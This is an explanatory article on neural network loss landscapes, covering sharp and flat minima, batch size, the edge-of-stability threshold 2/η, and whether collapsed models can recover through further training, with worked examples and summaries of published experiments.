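# Sharp minima, gradient descent and recovery from collapse in neural networks

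## Loss, curvature and what it means to be stuck

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the function fit a set of examples, and the loss is a single number that measures how badly it fits. The loss landscape is the surface formed by the loss over all possible settings of the weights. The usual training methods move downhill on this surface in small steps, and a method that only goes downhill can end up in a hollow. People who train networks therefore describe a model as stuck, often in a "sharp minimum", which is a hollow with steep sides. Some of them use the same idea to explain why a model whose outputs have gone badly wrong is hard to repair by further training.

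### Descent on a loss

In supervised learning each example pairs an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the name of the object in it. Write w for the list of weights, M for the number of examples and fᵢ(w) for the loss on example i. The training loss is the average:

L(w) = (1/M) Σ fᵢ(w)

Users of a network care about its error on inputs that were not used in training. Practitioners estimate this error, called the test error, on a separate set of examples. The test error can differ greatly from the training error, and E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, count controlling this gap among the hardest problems in the field.

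The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it, over and over:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The multiplier η is the learning rate, which sets the size of an update. Full-batch gradient descent computes the exact gradient over all M examples for each update. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of B examples, where B is the batch size. On a training set of 50,000 images, one pass through the data gives one full-batch update, or 1,000 SGD updates at B = 50. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives 32 to 512 as the typical range for B, and uses a tenth of the training set as its "large" batch.

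The batch gradient matches the full gradient on average but differs somewhat on any single step, and the error shrinks as the batch size B grows. SGD therefore generally reduces the loss, but some of its steps increase it. Full-batch descent has no such noise, so the same starting point and learning rate always give the same path.

### Minima, saddle points and curvature

Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero, at a critical point. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes local minima from saddle points. At a local minimum, no nearby point has a lower loss. A saddle point, like a mountain pass, has both higher and lower points nearby. The gradient is zero at both, so telling them apart requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and its eigenvalues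 give the curvature along each. If every eigenvalue is positive, the loss curves upward in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If at least one is negative, the point is what Lee and colleagues call a strict saddle.

The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, in the sense that Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, fix for the word. They illustrate it with a bowl in two weights whose curvatures are 20 and 1. With the axes along the two directions, the loss is

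L(x, y) = ½(20x² + y²)

and the minimum is at the origin. Move 0.1 away along x and the loss rises by 0.1. Move as far along y and it rises by 0.005. Now run gradient descent from (1, 1) with η = 0.09. The first step takes x from 1 to −0.8, clean across the trough, while y creeps from 1 to 0.91. Every later step multiplies x by −0.8 and y by 0.91, so that after ten steps x is at about 0.11 and y still at 0.39. A higher learning rate would speed up y, but above 0.1 the jumps in x would grow instead of shrinking, because full-batch gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

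A real network has millions of directions, most of them more like y than x. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around the sharp minima in their experiments rose steeply only within a small subspace (they give the example of about 5% of the dimensions) and was relatively flat in most other directions.

Researchers also use other measures of sharpness, and the numbers are not interchangeable. Keskar and colleagues searched a small box around the solution for the highest loss, because computing the eigenvalues required too much computation, and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead reports flatness, defined as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues. If the top eigenvalue doubles and the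 other nine stay the same, the sharpness also doubles, but this flatness drops by only about 7%.

Why a minimum can hold an optimiser when a saddle cannot is easiest to see on a second surface, which Lee and colleagues use as an example:

L(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y²

The function has two minima, at (0, 1) and (0, −1), both with a loss of −¼. Between them, at the origin, is a saddle with a loss of 0, where the curvature is +1 along x and −1 along y. A run that starts exactly on the x-axis converges to the saddle and stays there. A run that starts even slightly off the axis moves away from it faster and faster. With η = 0.1 and a starting y of 0.01, y passes 0.5 after 43 steps. If the run starts a hundred times closer to the axis, this takes about 90 steps. At either minimum, the loss rises in every direction, so after a small push the next few updates bring the weights back.

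Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a small enough learning rate and a random start has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle, but *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) warns that this doesn't guarantee speed. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin (2014) argued that saddles are a deeper obstacle than bad local minima because plateaus of high loss surround them. A run moving slowly across a plateau looks very much like a run at a minimum, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence of a minimum, sharp or otherwise. According to *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019), adding suitable small random perturbations lets gradient descent and SGD escape saddles in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights.

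### Basins and valleys

On the surface with two minima, gradient descent with small, noise-free steps reaches (0, 1) from any start with y > 0 and (0, −1) from any start with y < 0. These half-planes are the basins of the two minima. The lowest route between the minima crosses the saddle, so a run must climb at least ¼ to change basins.

Researchers map the basins of actual networks by training from many starting points and recording where each run ends. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) did this for minimal networks, with 1,000 passes through the data from each starting point. It sorted the starting points by whether two neurons' weights converged towards equal values, opposite values, or neither.

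Yang and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits with SGD, then continued training from a series of checkpoints with full-batch gradient descent. Without SGD's noise, each continuation could only move downhill from its checkpoint. Continuations from early checkpoints ended at networks that misclassified different test images. After some point in training, the continuations all ended at networks with much the same errors, which Yang and colleagues take as the point when the run became confined to one basin. The inference is reasonable, though similar errors are only indirect evidence that the networks are in the same basin. They also found barriers of higher loss on interpolated paths between the endpoints of independent runs, but a different path between the same endpoints might avoid the barrier.

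Low routes are a serious possibility because most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough weights to fit the training data in many different ways. E and colleagues cite a theorem by Cooper that the weight settings with zero training loss form a smooth surface of dimension m − n, for m weights and n examples. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, that leaves 950,000 dimensions in which the weights can move without spoiling the fit, and the curvature along them is zero. A minimum in such a network is like a spot on the floor of a valley, a connected region of low loss that may have sharper and flatter stretches. Because the loss is equal all along the floor, where a run ends up depends on the details of the training algorithm.

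### Leaving a neighbourhood, leaving a basin, regaining performance

"Escape" and "recovery" can each refer to more than one event. Suppose a run is at rest at (0, 1) on the two-minimum surface. If a noisy update moves y to 0.3, the run leaves the neighbourhood of its minimum but stays in the same basin, and descent will take it back. If the update instead moves y to −0.1, the run leaves the basin and descent leads to (0, −1). The loss there is also −¼, so leaving the basin has not lowered the loss.

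Performance can also recover without any change of basin. The run at y = 0.3 has a higher loss than it had at rest, and returns to its earlier loss by descending the slope it climbed. In an overparameterised network, the weights can also drift along the valley floor from a sharp stretch to a flat one, leaving the neighbourhood of one minimum after another without crossing a barrier.

Researchers can measure how a model regains performance from accuracy and time alone, without knowing the loss landscape. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, count the batches a model needs after a drop in accuracy to return to its best level from the ten batches before the drop. The drops followed resets, which return some or all of the weights to an earlier state. After full resets that lowered accuracy, recovery took 214 batches on average. A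 full reset immediately takes the weights out of any basin they may have been stuck in, but the model still needed more training to regain its performance.

*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also treats recovery as a length of time. In its one-dimensional test problem, recovery time scaled with the inverse square of the alignment between the training objective and the intended task, so halving the alignment roughly quadrupled the time. This alignment is a property of the objective, and it can be poor in a flat region or good in a sharp one.

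### Collapse, and the other "model collapse"

Collapse is a failure in which a model's outputs become degenerate, such as one class for every input, or its performance falls abruptly. The most exact definition comes from work on test-time adaptation, the practice of updating a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) calls a classifier collapsed if the probability that it predicts certain classes goes to zero even though those classes still occur among its inputs. For example, an animal classifier has collapsed if it sees ten species but answers only "cat" or "dog". This definition does not refer to curvature or minima. A model adapting without labels has to train on its own predictions, and an objective that rewards confident predictions can also reward collapse.

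"Model collapse" has a second meaning, which concerns generative models that train on the output of earlier generative models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, some of them conflicting. Two of the eight come from Shumailov and colleagues. In early collapse, the models lose the rare cases in the original data, and in late collapse, they blur its distinct kinds together. This process happens over generations of models and is caused by the data they train on, so each generation could find an excellent minimum of its own training loss and still be worse than the one before. The literature sometimes mixes the two meanings. For example, Lim and colleagues cite Shumailov's work for the collapse of a classifier that adapts at test time.

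### The claim in three parts

Lim and colleagues defend resets by arguing that networks often converge to sharp minima, that these are "tricky to escape" with standard gradient updates, and that a collapsed model's recovery is "nearly impossible" without a reset. They cite Keskar and colleagues on the minima and Hoang and colleagues on recovery.

Both sources support a narrower claim. Keskar and colleagues wrote that large-batch methods are "unable to escape basins of attraction" of sharp minimisers, but that the gradient noise in small-batch training pushes a run out of such basins and towards flatter regions. Hoang and colleagues call a collapsed model irrecoverable unless all its weights are reset to their initial values, but they say so in a remark attached to their definition. The theorems that follow cover how a simplified two-class model collapses and the state it reaches.

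To test the claim that networks settle in sharp minima, researchers can measure sharpness directly by computing the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, or a proxy for it, in networks of different sizes trained with different batch sizes. Stability theory also limits how sharp a minimum can be if gradient descent is to stay there at a given learning rate.

Whether gradient updates rarely leave sharp minima is partly a mathematical question about how long escape takes with and without noise. Experiments that change the optimiser or its settings mid-run can check the answers, provided they can distinguish a new basin from another part of the same valley.

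The evidence that collapse is hard to undo comes from continued training of damaged models in controlled experiments, adaptation benchmarks and large language-model runs. To conclude that sharp minima explain this difficulty, we also need evidence that the collapsed weights lie in a sharp minimum and that leaving it would restore performance.

Sharpness may also affect how easily a model collapses in the first place. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) steers models towards flat minima on the grounds that a large or noisy update barely changes the loss there, but raises it substantially at a sharp minimum. If so, a model at a sharp minimum collapses more easily, but this doesn't establish how hard it is for the model to recover.

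## Measurements of trained networks: batch size, network size and sharpness

The link between large batches and sharp minima goes back mainly to one set of experiments from 2016, in which Keskar and colleagues trained the same networks with small and with large batches. The large-batch networks fitted the training data about as well as the small-batch ones, but they made more errors on test data, and small changes to their weights raised the loss far more. Later work confirmed that batch size affects sharpness but weakened the case for much of what people have inferred from this.

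### Six networks, two batch sizes

The six networks were classifiers of ordinary design. F1 and F2 were fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. F1 classified handwritten digits and F2 classified fragments of recorded speech. The other four were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. C1 (shallow) and C2 (deep) sorted small colour photographs into the ten classes of the standard CIFAR-10 dataset. C3 and C4 had the same designs as C1 and C2 respectively, but used the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

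Keskar and colleagues trained each network five times with small batches of 256 examples and five times with large batches of a tenth of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that sets a separate step size for each weight, for both batch sizes. The runs started from different random weights and stopped only when the loss no longer improved.

The box they searched around each solution let every weight wᵢ move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1). With w′ for the point of highest loss found in it, their measure is:

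box sharpness = 100 × (L(w′) − L(w)) / (1 + L(w))

The search ran for only ten iterations, so it may have missed the true maximum. With ε = 0.001, the averages were:

| Network | Data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Box sharpness, small batch | Box sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| F2 | Speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
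| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| C2 | CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| C4 | CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% throughout. For C2 it was 99.99%, so the training loss was close to zero. A box sharpness of 925 therefore means the loss reached about 9.3 somewhere in the box. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3. Around the small-batch solution, the search found no loss above about 0.09.

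Only a few directions were steep, but the difference in sharpness also appeared in random 100-dimensional subspaces. In these, C2's box sharpness was 25 at the large-batch solution and 0.95 at the small-batch one.

Keskar and colleagues concluded that large-batch networks do worse on test data because they converge to sharp minima, but some of their results fit this poorly. F1, which classifies digits, had a 167-fold difference in box sharpness and lost 0.2 points of accuracy, while C3, which classifies photographs, had a ninefold difference and lost 3.1 points. That comparison is loose, because digits are much easier to classify. Also, when they raised the batch size step by step, test accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 500 for C1 and 15,000 for F2, but most of the increase in box sharpness had already happened by then.

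To try to recover the lost accuracy, the researchers retrained the four convolutional networks on images that were randomly flipped, rotated and shifted, a technique called data augmentation. C4 reached 65.9% accuracy with large batches, against 63.1% with small batches, and C2 reached 90.3% against 89.8%. C1 and C3 came within 1.6 points of their small-batch results. The large-batch networks had therefore regained most or all of the lost accuracy, but they were still at sharp minima, with box sharpness between 104 and 469.

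The effect of batch size on sharpness itself has held up. Cohen and colleagues computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue directly while training a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with SGD, and found that smaller batches gave lower sharpness. With large batches, sharpness rose to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and hovered just above it, as in full-batch gradient descent. That is a sharpness of about 200 at η = 0.01 and about 100 at η = 0.02. The sharpness of a large-batch solution therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the batch size.

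### Too few updates

One pass through CIFAR-10 gives about 390 updates at a batch size of 128 but only 12 at 4,096. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that this shortage of updates causes the loss of accuracy in large-batch training. They tested this by removing its differences from small-batch training one at a time.

Their main example was ResNet44, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. It reached 92.83% with batches of 128 and 86.10% with batches of 4,096. They first raised the learning rate. The random part of an SGD update has a covariance of roughly

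(η²/B) G

where G depends on the gradients of the individual examples. To keep this constant as B grows, η must grow with the square root of B, so a batch 32 times larger calls for a learning rate 5.7 times higher. This change alone brought accuracy to 89.30%.

Hoffer and colleagues next changed the batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and spread across the batch. Batch size therefore affects what the network computes. They calculated these statistics on groups of 128 examples within the large batch, and accuracy rose to 90.50%. Finally, they lengthened the training schedule 32-fold so that the large-batch run made as many updates as the small-batch run. Accuracy reached 93.07%, slightly above the small-batch result.

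They repeated this with five other networks, including F1, C1 and C3 from Keskar's study. In four of the five, the fully adjusted large-batch run was more accurate than the small-batch run, and in the fifth it was 0.13 points less accurate. The adjusted run processes 32 times as much data, so the experiment shows that large batches can reach the same accuracy, but not that they save any work.

Hoffer and colleagues found that a plateau is a poor signal to stop training. When they kept training at the high initial learning rate after the validation error (the error on held-out images) had levelled off, the error showed no visible change for a long time, but it fell further once they lowered the learning rate, and the final network was better. Keskar and colleagues' runs may therefore have been too short, even though they trained until the loss stopped improving.

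Other researchers looked for ways to use large batches without the extra passes. Hoffer and colleagues report that Goyal and colleagues used large batches to significantly speed up training of a residual network on the much larger ImageNet dataset. After a warm-up period, Goyal and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. The reasoning is that a run with 1/32 as many updates covers the same distance if each step is 32 times longer. Hoffer and colleagues found that this linear rule worked less well than the square-root rule on CIFAR-10.

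Neither rule works for arbitrarily large batches. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2021) gives 32,000 as an example of a batch size beyond which accuracy degrades. It also cites evidence from Masters and Luschi that the range of learning rates that allow stable training narrows as the batch grows, which restricts both rules.

Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada (2022), in *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks*, doubt that the number of updates fully explains the accuracy gap. They cite studies in which the gap persisted despite unlimited training, and in which raising the learning rate failed at very large batch sizes. They propose a different cause, redundancy in a layer's outputs. If these outputs are put in a table with one row per unit and one column per example in the batch, the columns become closer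 to redundant as the batch grows. They measure this by counting very small singular values (numbers that are zero when some columns are exact combinations of others). They argue that the redundancy makes the solution overly sensitive to small changes in the layer's outputs, and report that the count correlates with batch size and training loss. But the correlation with batch size is partly built into the measure, because adding columns to such a table can only lower its smallest singular value, even if the weights stay the same.

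### A sharp endpoint is not evidence of a trap

Keskar and colleagues explained their results by saying that large-batch runs cannot leave the basins of sharp minima. Their accuracy and sharpness figures are for networks at the end of training, and a run can end at a sharp point without having been trapped there.

A large-batch run may simply not have travelled far. Keskar and colleagues found that small-batch runs ended 3 to 10 times farther from their starting weights than large-batch runs. Hoffer and colleagues found that, early in training, this distance grew with the logarithm of the number of updates at every batch size. At that rate, a run needs a million updates to travel twice as far as it did in its first 1,000. A large-batch run makes far fewer updates, so it would lag behind even if nothing were holding it back.

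Hoffer and colleagues first explained the slow growth in distance with a model from physics, in which a particle wanders over a random landscape. The farther it goes, the higher the barriers it must cross, and the time to cross each one grows exponentially with its height. If the model is right, barriers slow down runs at every batch size. However, they later noted that the distance also grows logarithmically in logistic regression when the two classes are separable. That loss is convex, so it has no barriers. Logarithmic growth therefore doesn't show that a run is crossing barriers.

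The learning rate η may also explain the sharpness measured in large-batch runs. If a run ends with a sharpness near 2/η, as in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the measured value may depend more on η than on the minimum the run happened to reach. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether a run is trapped. For example, they can push the weights away and see whether they return, or change the batch size partway through training, as Keskar and colleagues did in a warm-start test.

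### One function, two sharpnesses

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection, about what sharpness measures. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(z, 0) for an input z. If we multiply all the weights going into a ReLU by a positive number α and divide all the weights coming out by α, the two changes cancel. The network still computes the same function, but the curvature of the loss changes.

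The smallest possible example has one ReLU, an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, so that the network computes v·max(ux, 0). Suppose the training set is a single example with input 1 and correct output 1. For positive u, the squared-error loss is

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

Every point with uv = 1 is a minimum with zero loss, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues u² + v² and 0. At u = v = 1 the sharpness is 2. Setting α = 10 gives u = 10 and v = 0.1, where the sharpness is 100.01, about fifty times higher. Both networks give the same output for every input (for example, 3 for an input of 3 and 0 for an input of −3), so they have the same test error.

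Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, if the Hessian there is not zero, some choice of α makes the sharpness arbitrarily large. They also considered defining flatness as the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low. By that definition every minimum is infinitely flat (unless one layer's weights are all zero), because the region includes every rescaling of the weights and so extends without limit.

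Keskar's box is wider for larger weights, which reduces the difference in sharpness between the two minima. With ε = 0.001, the highest loss in the box is about 0.000008 at the first minimum and 0.000073 at the second, so the fiftyfold difference shrinks to about ninefold. In 2021, Kwon and colleagues introduced *adaptive sharpness*, which changes each weight in proportion to its size. A 1% change in u and v then has the same effect on the loss at both minima, so the difference disappears.

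Dinh's proof shows that sharpness can be misleading, and there is some reason to suspect that it was in Keskar's experiments. All six of Keskar's networks used batch normalisation, which cancels the overall scale of the weights in the layer before it. If those weights triple in size, the normalised outputs stay the same but the curvature falls to a ninth. Small-batch runs moved much farther from their starting point, and if part of that movement made the weights larger, part of the difference in sharpness reflects weight size alone. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness also often differs for this reason between models trained with different optimisers.

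The objection matters less when the question is whether an optimiser stays at a minimum, because that depends on sharpness in the ordinary sense, whatever sharpness implies about test error. At η = 0.1, full-batch gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is below 20, so it can settle at u = v = 1 but not at u = 10, v = 0.1, even though the two networks compute the same function.

### Does sharpness predict test error?

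The traditional argument for flat minima is that they give simpler descriptions of the data, and simpler descriptions tend to hold up better on new data. The weights at a flat minimum can be rounded without spoiling the fit, so they take less information to write down. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces this argument to work by Hinton and van Camp in 1993 and by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997.

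Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test so far in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They used adaptive sharpness, so the rescaling objection doesn't apply, and compared networks of the same design trained on the same data with different settings. They calculated the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if the sharper of two networks always has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower.

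One set consisted of 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, depending on the version of the measure. Another set consisted of versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on a much larger collection of images, that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with many different settings. Sharpness did not predict which of these did best on ordinary test images, and the flatter networks did consistently worse on unusual ones, such as sketches. A third set consisted of 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. Their errors on one set of harder test sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but no correlation with sharpness exceeded 0.04.

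Keskar's networks were older and smaller, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation, sharper ones had higher test error. Across all the residual networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. For the vision transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

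Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate, and networks trained at higher rates were flatter. This suggests why earlier studies found a correlation between sharpness and test accuracy. A higher learning rate and a smaller batch both add noise to SGD. When a network trains from scratch, this noise often improves test accuracy and also lowers sharpness, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can damage what the network has already learned, in which case the flatter networks perform worse, as with CLIP.

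Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, also found that the relation between sharpness and test accuracy depended on what made the networks differ. They estimated the size of the low-loss region around a solution by moving the weights in 500 random directions until the training loss passed a threshold. When they varied the batch size, larger regions corresponded to higher test accuracy, as Keskar had found. They then varied the amount of training data. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they compared networks trained on all the images with networks trained on a small fraction, using the loss on that fraction to measure the regions around both. The networks trained on all the images were much more accurate on test images but had far smaller low-loss regions. Networks trained only on the small fraction never ended up in such regions. Fan and colleagues suggest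 that the small regions are hard to find.

There is no general theoretical rule linking flatness to low test error either. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings flatness provably implies low test error. In others, some of the flattest networks fail on new data, and methods that seek flat minima may or may not fail too. Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, showed on artificial data that tighter boundaries between classes can raise sharpness even when the network classifies new points perfectly.

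A damaged model that moves from a sharp minimum to a flatter one does not necessarily perform better, so researchers have to measure its performance separately.

### Wider networks, deeper networks and one extra neuron

The claim that overparameterised networks settle in sharp minima is separate from the claim about large batches and has weaker evidence. Part of the confusion comes from the eigenvalues of the Hessian. In an overparameterised network that fits its data, most of them are at or near zero, but a few may be very large.

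The zeros follow from counting. The Hessian of the loss on one example is the sum of two terms:

JᵀAJ + Σ (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ) ∇²zⱼ

Here the zⱼ are the network's outputs, J contains their slopes with respect to the weights, ℓ is the loss as a function of the outputs, and A is the curvature of ℓ. When the network fits the example exactly under squared error, ∂ℓ/∂zⱼ is zero and the second term vanishes. The first term has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the network has outputs. With one output, each example adds at most one non-zero eigenvalue, which is why the valley floor has 950,000 flat dimensions in a network with a million weights and 50,000 examples. In the network with the two weights u and v, one example likewise leaves one zero eigenvalue.

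This count is the same at sharp and flat minima. It also does not limit the largest eigenvalue, so the loss can be flat in 95% of directions while the largest eigenvalue is still too large for the learning rate.

To see how network size affects the largest eigenvalue, their measure of sharpness, Cohen and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied the width from 32 to 1,024 units per layer. They followed the path of steepest descent in very small steps so that the learning rate would not limit the sharpness. Wider networks had lower peak sharpness, averaged over five random starts, although with the standard scaling of the weights the researchers could not tell whether the trend continued from 512 to 1,024 units. Sharpness rose more during training as they increased the depth from one hidden layer to four, and also with larger training sets.

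Adding weights can therefore make a network flatter or sharper, depending on where they go. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, Chen and colleagues suggested in 2022 that vision transformers converge to very sharp minima under standard training. This is better support for the claim, but it concerns only one type of network and does not isolate the effect of having more weights.

Extra weights can also remove bad minima altogether. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied this by training a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network with 17 ReLU neurons. They calculated the loss over all possible inputs, so the student's only difficulty was finding the right weights. A student with 17 neurons could match the teacher perfectly, but only 13.09% of 10,000 random starts led to a perfect match.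 The rest mostly ended at local minima where one or more student neurons pointed the opposite way from the teacher's. The other neurons had adjusted to compensate, so reversing a wrong neuron would at first have raised the loss.

One extra neuron raised the success rate to 59.29%, and two raised it to 99.63%. The table gives the share of starts that ended with each number of reversed neurons:

| Reversed neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
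|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect match) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Minima with one reversed neuron disappeared once the student network had one extra neuron, but minima with several reversed neurons remained, and some runs still ended in them. In a separate comparison of optimisers, plain gradient descent with two extra neurons succeeded in only 77.50% of runs, so the near-perfect success rate is uncertain.

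Huang and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent could escape the bad minima. They placed the student at one, added small random changes to all its weights and let gradient descent continue. A student with 17 neurons returned to the minimum, but adding an initially inactive neuron turned the same point into a saddle, and the student moved away. Extra capacity therefore made bad solutions easier to leave in this setting. The study did not measure sharpness, and it uses "overparameterised" to mean having more neurons than the teacher, rather than more weights than training examples.

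### Batch size in language models

Developers of large language models now choose a batch size mainly for efficiency. Large batches let many processors work in parallel. Beyond a certain size, though, the model learns less from each token (a word or piece of a word), so a run with a fixed amount of text ends with a higher loss. The *critical batch size* is the largest batch size that avoids a substantial increase in loss.

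*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) sets its batch sizes with a formula from Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical size B* depends mainly on the total number of training tokens D:

B* = 22.91 × D^0.47

This gives batches of about 390,000 tokens for a run of a billion tokens, and about 4.1 million for the longest run in the study, which used 152 billion. To be safe, the researchers reduced each figure by 20% and rounded it down to a power of two. At the critical size, the billion-token run would make about 2,600 updates and the longest run about 37,000. Keskar's large-batch runs, by comparison, made ten updates per pass through the data.

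The critical size also changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it directly in OLMo, a family of language models, and found that it was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. The pattern was the same for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. This suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grows. Trained this way, the 1-billion-weight model reached a slightly lower loss than in its original run, with 43% fewer updates.

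Other work questions whether large batches are needed. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) argues against gradient accumulation, describing it as "wasteful" in its subtitle. In this common technique, a developer whose hardware can hold only small batches adds up the gradients from several of them before making one update.

Keskar and colleagues had also suggested increasing the batch size during training, but for a different reason. They thought the noise of small batches would first carry the run into a flat basin, where large batches could then safely finish training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* argues that large batches waste more data early in training than later, which doesn't depend on whether minima are flat or sharp. The OLMo result is compatible with both explanations, because a lower loss after fewer updates doesn't show whether the small early batches kept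 the run out of a sharp minimum.

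## Stability theory and full-batch tests: when gradient descent stays and when it is expelled

Without sampling noise, whether gradient descent stays at a minimum depends on the curvature there and on the learning rate η. A simple calculation near the minimum gives a curvature limit of 2/η.

### The threshold on a parabola

Take a loss with a single weight x and constant curvature a:

L(x) = ½ax²

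The gradient is ax, so one update replaces x with x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x. The minimum is at 0, which makes x the error. After t steps the error is

x_t = (1 − ηa)^t x₀

The error shrinks if the factor 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means a < 2/η. If a = 20, as along the steep axis of the bowl with curvatures 20 and 1, then η = 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8 and the error shrinks. With η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, so a run stays at the minimum only if it starts exactly there. Otherwise it moves farther away with every step, and an error of 0.001 grows past 1 in 38 steps.

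With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η is enough to drive gradient descent away from the minimum, however flat the other directions are. The escape is slow just above the threshold. If the sharpness exceeds 2/η by 1%, each step multiplies the error along the sharpest direction by −1.02, and the error takes 35 steps to double in size.

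On a parabola, a run above the threshold keeps moving away from the minimum. Other surfaces change shape farther from the minimum, so the run may end up somewhere else. On the earlier surface with two minima, L(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², the curvature along y is 2 at both minima, so they are stable for η below 1. At η = 1.2, a run that starts at y = 1.01 moves away from the minimum at y = 1 but stays in its basin, where it ends up alternating between 1.14 and 0.73. At η = 1.7, the jumps can be long enough to reach the other basin. From y = 0.73, the next two updates lead to 1.31 and then −0.28.

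If the sharpness at a minimum exceeds 2/η, noise-free gradient descent is guaranteed to leave the neighbourhood of that minimum. Whether it also leaves the basin depends on the loss surface farther from the minimum, which the Hessian at the minimum does not describe.

### Networks rise to the threshold and stay there

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues tested how far this calculation applies to neural networks. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images by full-batch gradient descent. At η = 2/600, the sharpness rose through nearly all of training but stayed below the threshold of 600. They called this rise progressive sharpening.

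At η = 0.01 the sharpness reached the threshold of 200. The weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as they would on a parabola, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The loss then resumed its fall, with many small rises, whereas on a parabola the run would have diverged. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. They found it in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a transformer trained on text.

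The researchers also trained a larger network, a VGG (a deep convolutional network) with batch normalisation, on all of CIFAR-10. When they followed the path of steepest descent in near-infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to keep the sharpness below the threshold along that whole path. Yet the same network trained to completion in 329 steps at η = 0.16, where the threshold is only 12.5. Very sharp regions therefore lie on this network's path of steepest descent, but a practical learning rate keeps full-batch gradient descent out of them.

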